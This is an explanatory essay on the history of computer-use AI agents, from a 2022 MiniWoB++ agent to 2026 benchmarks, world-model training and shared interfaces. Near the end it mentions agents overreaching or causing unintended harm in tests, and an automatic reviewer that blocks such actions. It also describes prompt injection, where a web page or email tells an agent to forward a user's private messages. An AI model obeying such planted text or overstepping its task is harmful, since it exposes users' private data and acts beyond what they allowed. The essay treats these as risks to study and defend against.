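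How much this matters depends on the claim. The gap between 0.3 for cloning alone and 0.935 for the full agent and the effect of removing the DOM are both too large for luck to be a likely explanation. The tie with people is less secure, because a second run could easily have scored a point or two higher or lower. Results for individual tasks are weaker still, and the authors warn of significant variance in the scaling curves for single tasks. Even the zero on terminal could be one unlucky run, though it would also be a problem if one agent in three learned nothing on a task.

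MiniWoB++'s instructions are also simple, a limitation that more runs would not fix. Humphreys and colleagues wrote that a useful assistant has to understand what a person wants and turn that goal into actions on a device, and that MiniWoB++ "hides the complexity" of understanding the person. Its instructions are mostly scripted, and each corresponds exactly to an outcome that a program can check. The book-flight instruction always names both airports and the date. Someone asking a colleague to book a flight might leave out the date, assume the colleague knows about a noon meeting, and not mention that they would dislike a cheap ticket with two changes.

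The reward is equally convenient because it arrives immediately, contains little noise and is trivial to compute. This let CC-Net practise over billions of frames, which accounts for the difference between 0.3 and 0.935. Ordinary websites don't provide such a reward.

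## From the 2022 agent to the computer-use agents of 2026

### Phones instead of toy web pages

Lillicrap's next papers on the subject moved from MiniWoB++ to Android phones. *Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023) released 715,142 recordings of people carrying out instructions on emulated phones. The recordings contain screenshots but nothing like the DOM, because Android's structured description of the screen is often incomplete or missing. They represent each gesture as two points, where the finger touches the screen and where it lifts. If the points nearly coincide, the gesture is a tap. Otherwise it is a drag or a scroll.

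The dataset is less varied than its size suggests. About 87% of the recordings show Google's own apps and cover just 306 instructions. The rest span some 30,000 instructions across many other apps and websites.

The team used this data to compare a transformer agent trained from scratch by behavioural cloning with PaLM 2, a Google language model given a text description of the screen and five worked examples. Both relied on separate software to pick out the text and icons in each screenshot. The behavioural-cloning agent's actions matched the recorded ones 73.1% of the time, compared with 39.6% for PaLM 2. On unfamiliar apps and websites, the figures were 59.7% and 35.8%.

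The comparison was uneven, which makes PaLM 2's defeat less clear than it looks. The model had no training on the recordings beyond its five examples. It could also tap only the elements that the software had detected, and a third of the test episodes included a tap somewhere else. It scored 58% on the actions it could perform. Rawles and colleagues suggested trying a multimodal model that takes in raw pixels and can touch any point on the screen, and the leading agents later came to work roughly this way.

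Agreement with a recording doesn't show whether an agent finished the task, so *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024), which Lillicrap also co-authored, uses a program to inspect the phone itself after each attempt. If the task was to send a text message, for example, the program looks for that message in the phone's messaging database. There are 116 tasks in 20 real apps, and their names, dates and amounts change at random between attempts, as in MiniWoB++.

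The best agent in the paper, a prompted GPT-4 Turbo, completed 30.6% of the tasks, while people completed 80.0%. Its score varied between 26.3% and 33.2% over three sets of random details. The agent used a far more capable model than CC-Net had two years earlier, but it still did best with only Android's text description of the screen, and adding screenshots lowered its score to 25.4%. It also had trouble with sliders, with editing text and with remembering what it had read in another app.

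### Practising inside a world model

An agent can practise on AndroidWorld because an emulator is easy to reset, unlike a robot or somebody's mailbox. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) looked for a way for agents to practise without touching the real environment. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions, and never entered the game during training.

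Training had three stages. A network first learned to predict the next frames of video from the previous frames and the player's actions. This network is the world model. The team then added a policy, trained by behavioural cloning, and a second output that predicts reward. Finally, the policy practised inside the world model's predictions, using the predicted rewards to improve. In this last stage the policy minimises

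L = ½ · mean[ln π(a | s) where A < 0] − ½ · mean[ln π(a | s) where A ≥ 0] + 0.3 · mean[KL(π ‖ π₀)]

Here, s is the imagined situation and A is the advantage, as in V-MPO. The first term makes worse-than-expected actions less likely and the second makes the others more likely. Only the sign of A matters, so a very good action counts no more than a slightly good one. The last term penalises drift from π₀, a frozen copy of the cloned policy. Humphreys and colleagues had suggested this order of training but had not tested it.

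The team ran 1,000 hour-long episodes in new worlds. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7% of them, making it the first agent to do so after learning only from recordings. Experienced players take about 20 minutes on average to find diamonds. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, an earlier milestone, in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for a policy trained by imitation and built on Gemma 3, a pretrained Google model that handles images and text. Dreamer 4 followed a fixed sequence of prompts specifying which item to pursue next, so these results test its skill at each stage more than its ability to plan the whole route.

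The ablations support both parts of the method. Without the imagined practice, the agent took longer and succeeded less often, especially on the hardest items. Learning to predict video of the game was also better preparation for this game than general pretraining. Among policies trained only by cloning, the one built on the world model did better than the one built on Gemma 3, and both did better than a policy trained from scratch.

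In another experiment, Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on all the video but gave it the recorded actions for only 100 hours. It still got 85% of the benefit of having every action on one measure of prediction quality, and all of the benefit on another. A similar result for desktop software would be valuable because screen recordings without a log of clicks are much easier to find than recordings with one.

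Training inside a world model may not carry over easily to computer use. Dreamer 4's world model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the imagined inventory sometimes blur or turn into something else. A player can often cope with that, but an agent practising in an imagined inbox would probably learn very little about forwarding an email if the sender's name might change between frames.

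### Starting from a pretrained model

Current agents, unlike CC-Net, start from large multimodal models already trained on huge amounts of text and images. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) describes how this change happened.

Two years earlier, general models could not click precisely. Developers drew numbered boxes over the screenshot for the model to choose from, or used a second model to locate the target. Researchers then produced training data automatically by pairing screenshots with element positions from the underlying software. One model can now write the coordinates of a click as ordinary text. Developers later added RL in many automatically generated environments, each with a task and a way to check the outcome. They are now also working on speed.

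Pretraining supplies much of what CC-Net lacked with its 370-word vocabulary and ready-made text strings. A pretrained model can read whatever is on the screen and write a reply in its own words, and it has general knowledge, such as what a calendar is for. The agents that Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested in *CUA-Speedrun* also receive far more visual detail, in screenshots of 1920 by 1080 pixels, about 57 times as many as CC-Net received.

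The rest of the design resembles the 2022 agent's. The newer agents take screenshots as input and produce mouse and keyboard actions, and their training still combines examples with RL.

### Past the human baseline

OSWorld is the usual yardstick for desktop agents, and people complete 72.4% of its tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results for the current version. These were the best scores at the time among models that used only the screen, mouse and keyboard:

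| Date of result | Model | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| April 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

In December 2025, an agent that could also write code scored 72.6%, just above the human baseline. Models limited to the screen passed the baseline in the spring of 2026. In September 2026, Aggarwal and colleagues measured scores as high as 91.6%, but their tests used a selection of 50 tasks and gave partial credit. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash both reached that score in about two minutes per task. Gemini cost $0.11 per task and Astra $0.71.

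However, OSWorld's tasks are fixed, and D'Oro and colleagues had shown that a script replaying recorded clicks could match a leading model on them. A high score is good evidence of skill only if the agent hasn't effectively seen the answers. OSWorld's tasks are also short. The 108 tasks in its successor, OSWorld 2.0, take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, ahead of 70.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI estimates that Astra needs roughly 40 minutes per task. The scores are the average share of checkpoints that an agent passes, not the share of tasks it finishes. An agent that files nine invoices correctly and loses the tenth would get most of the credit, but its user would still have to find the missing one.

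### The bet on a shared interface

The 2022 paper was based on the idea that an agent using the same controls as a person could eventually do the whole range of things people do on computers. Toby Pohlen, one of its authors, pursued a similar idea as a founding member of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In February, Law (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Says AI Will Simulate Entire Companies* that Pohlen was leading a division called Macrohard. Pohlen described its goal as a "human emulator" that could do anything a person can do on a computer. His team estimated that 80 to 95% of the world's software runs through a graphical interface, so agents limited to direct software connections cannot use most of it. The Macrohard agent was still in development at the time and had no release date.

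Aggarwal and Welleck tested the bet well outside ordinary office software. They entered one computer-use agent, running on Gemini Flash models, in four competitions on navigating and interpreting physical scenes. They built a program with on-screen controls for each competition but did not change the agent's design. In one competition, the agent explored a 3D scan of a room and clicked the part that someone would have to use, such as a drawer handle. It came first in that competition, and second, third and sixth in the others.

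These results are impressive for an agent with no special training for any of the contests, but the programs did some of the work. In the drawer-handle contest, specialised networks inside the program turned the agent's click into a precise 3D outline, and one of them had trained on data for that task. The agent explored, chose a target, pointed at it and judged the result. Those skills carried over from ordinary software, a kind of transfer for which the 2022 experiments could provide only tentative evidence.

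A shared interface also lets agents use instructions written for people. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a tutorial for each task, taken from the web or written by another model. One copy of a model proposed three actions, and another copy judged which was best. With Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model from Alibaba, tutorials raised the success rate on OSWorld from 47.4% to 57.4%. On less familiar scientific software, it rose from 18.3% to 40.2%.

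The team then let the judge see the consequences of each action before choosing one. They carried out each action on a virtual machine, saved the screenshots and reset the machine, rather than relying on a learned world model, which could make mistakes. The OSWorld score rose only from 57.4% to 58.0%, even when the judge saw the actual results three steps ahead, because it often failed to recognise whether a task was finished.

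This result is discouraging for agents that use a world model to look ahead, at least with the Qwen models in the study. It is much less relevant to Dreamer 4, which used its world model for training and acted without looking ahead. But a judge that can't tell whether the email has been sent could undermine either method, because training in imagination also needs reliable reward predictions.

Agents and people still don't fully share an interface, because people watch and listen continuously. Li and Shi (2026), in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use*, point out that a typical agent takes one screenshot every three to five seconds and receives no audio. Modern agents perceive what is on the screen much better than CC-Net did, but CC-Net observed it more often, about twice a second. Even that was too slow for the simon-says task.

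Li and Shi built 100 browser tasks that depend on events such as spoken instructions, rotating product reviews and messages that vanish after a moment. They then added software that captures changes between screenshots, transcribes speech and has the model write notes on what it has seen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 38% to 82% without retraining. About 19 points of the gain came from a better-organised record of the page, including a list of its elements, and the other 25 came from the added visual and audio information. Performance on browser games generally fell because the added processing slowed the agents' reactions. Gemini 3 Flash improved by only nine points because the extra images interfered with its ability to act.

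Speeding up the loop alone doesn't solve the problem. Aggarwal and colleagues cut the delay between an action and the next screenshot from two or three seconds to less than 30 milliseconds. In one case Astra opened a "Save As" window but received a screenshot taken before the window had appeared, and it got a useful one 5.8 seconds later. Models trained with slow screenshots will probably need further training with fast ones.

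### Why click at all?

Code is often a more direct way to instruct a computer than clicking. An agent can rename a thousand files with a few lines of code, while an agent limited to the mouse has to edit each name or find a program that renames files in bulk. Code is also exact, and it doesn't stop working when someone moves a button. When a program has an API, an interface for other software, an agent can request an action directly and get a clear error message if it fails.

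The leaderboard gives some support to this case. The top entry in August 2026, at 90.2%, could write code as well as operate the screen. In a closer comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% with the screen alone and 81.5% inside Pointer Agent, a system that also lets it use code. Pointer Agent may help in other ways too, so code may not account for the whole difference.

When an API offers the same operations as the screen, the advantage in success rate may be small. Aggarwal and Welleck gave the same model either on-screen controls or text commands for their four competition programs. The results differed by at most four points, and each interface did better on two of the programs. Speed and cost could still favour text commands where they exist, so the sensible design is an agent that uses code when possible and the screen otherwise. Humphreys and colleagues found no benefit from adding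 DOM commands to CC-Net's mouse and keyboard, but they tested it on MiniWoB++, which has no bulk tasks, such as renaming a thousand files, where code could help.

### Acting in real accounts

Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse act in people's own accounts, where an email forwarded to the wrong person can't be taken back. When an agent makes the same mistake in MiniWoB++, it loses some reward and the page resets.

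Some mistakes will come from misreading what the user wants, because real requests leave things out. An agent that can do more has more ways to fill those gaps badly, but if it asks about every detail, the user might as well do the job. OpenAI writes that Astra fills in routine gaps from context, asks when the answer could change the outcome and waits for the user on consequential decisions. It is hard to recognise which decisions are consequential, because the same action, such as accepting a meeting, may be a much more serious commitment for some users than for others.

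Other people can also try to mislead the agent. Rawles and colleagues warned in 2023 that attackers could manipulate what a deployed model sees on the screen. A web page or an email might contain an instruction to forward the user's private messages. The agent has to read that text to do its job, but must treat it as information rather than as a request from the user. CC-Net's tiny vocabulary would have made it a poor target for such an attack. The ability to understand any sentence makes current agents useful but also exposes them to these attacks.

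OpenAI has measured how often agents cause harm or other unintended results in computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra did so in 2.4% of cases, compared with 22.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 did so in 9.5% and 11.5%. This is OpenAI's internal benchmark, and its own model did best. The tasks are deliberately difficult, so the figures are not error rates for everyday use. They are also more relevant to the risk of careless or overreaching agents than to the risk of hostile web pages.

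All those figures are for agents without the protections that OpenAI normally gives its users. One of these is an automatic reviewer that can block an agent's actions. With the reviewer switched on, Astra's rate fell to 1.8% and Sol's to 4.3%. For Sol, the older model, adding the reviewer prevented nearly as many bad outcomes as replacing it with Astra.
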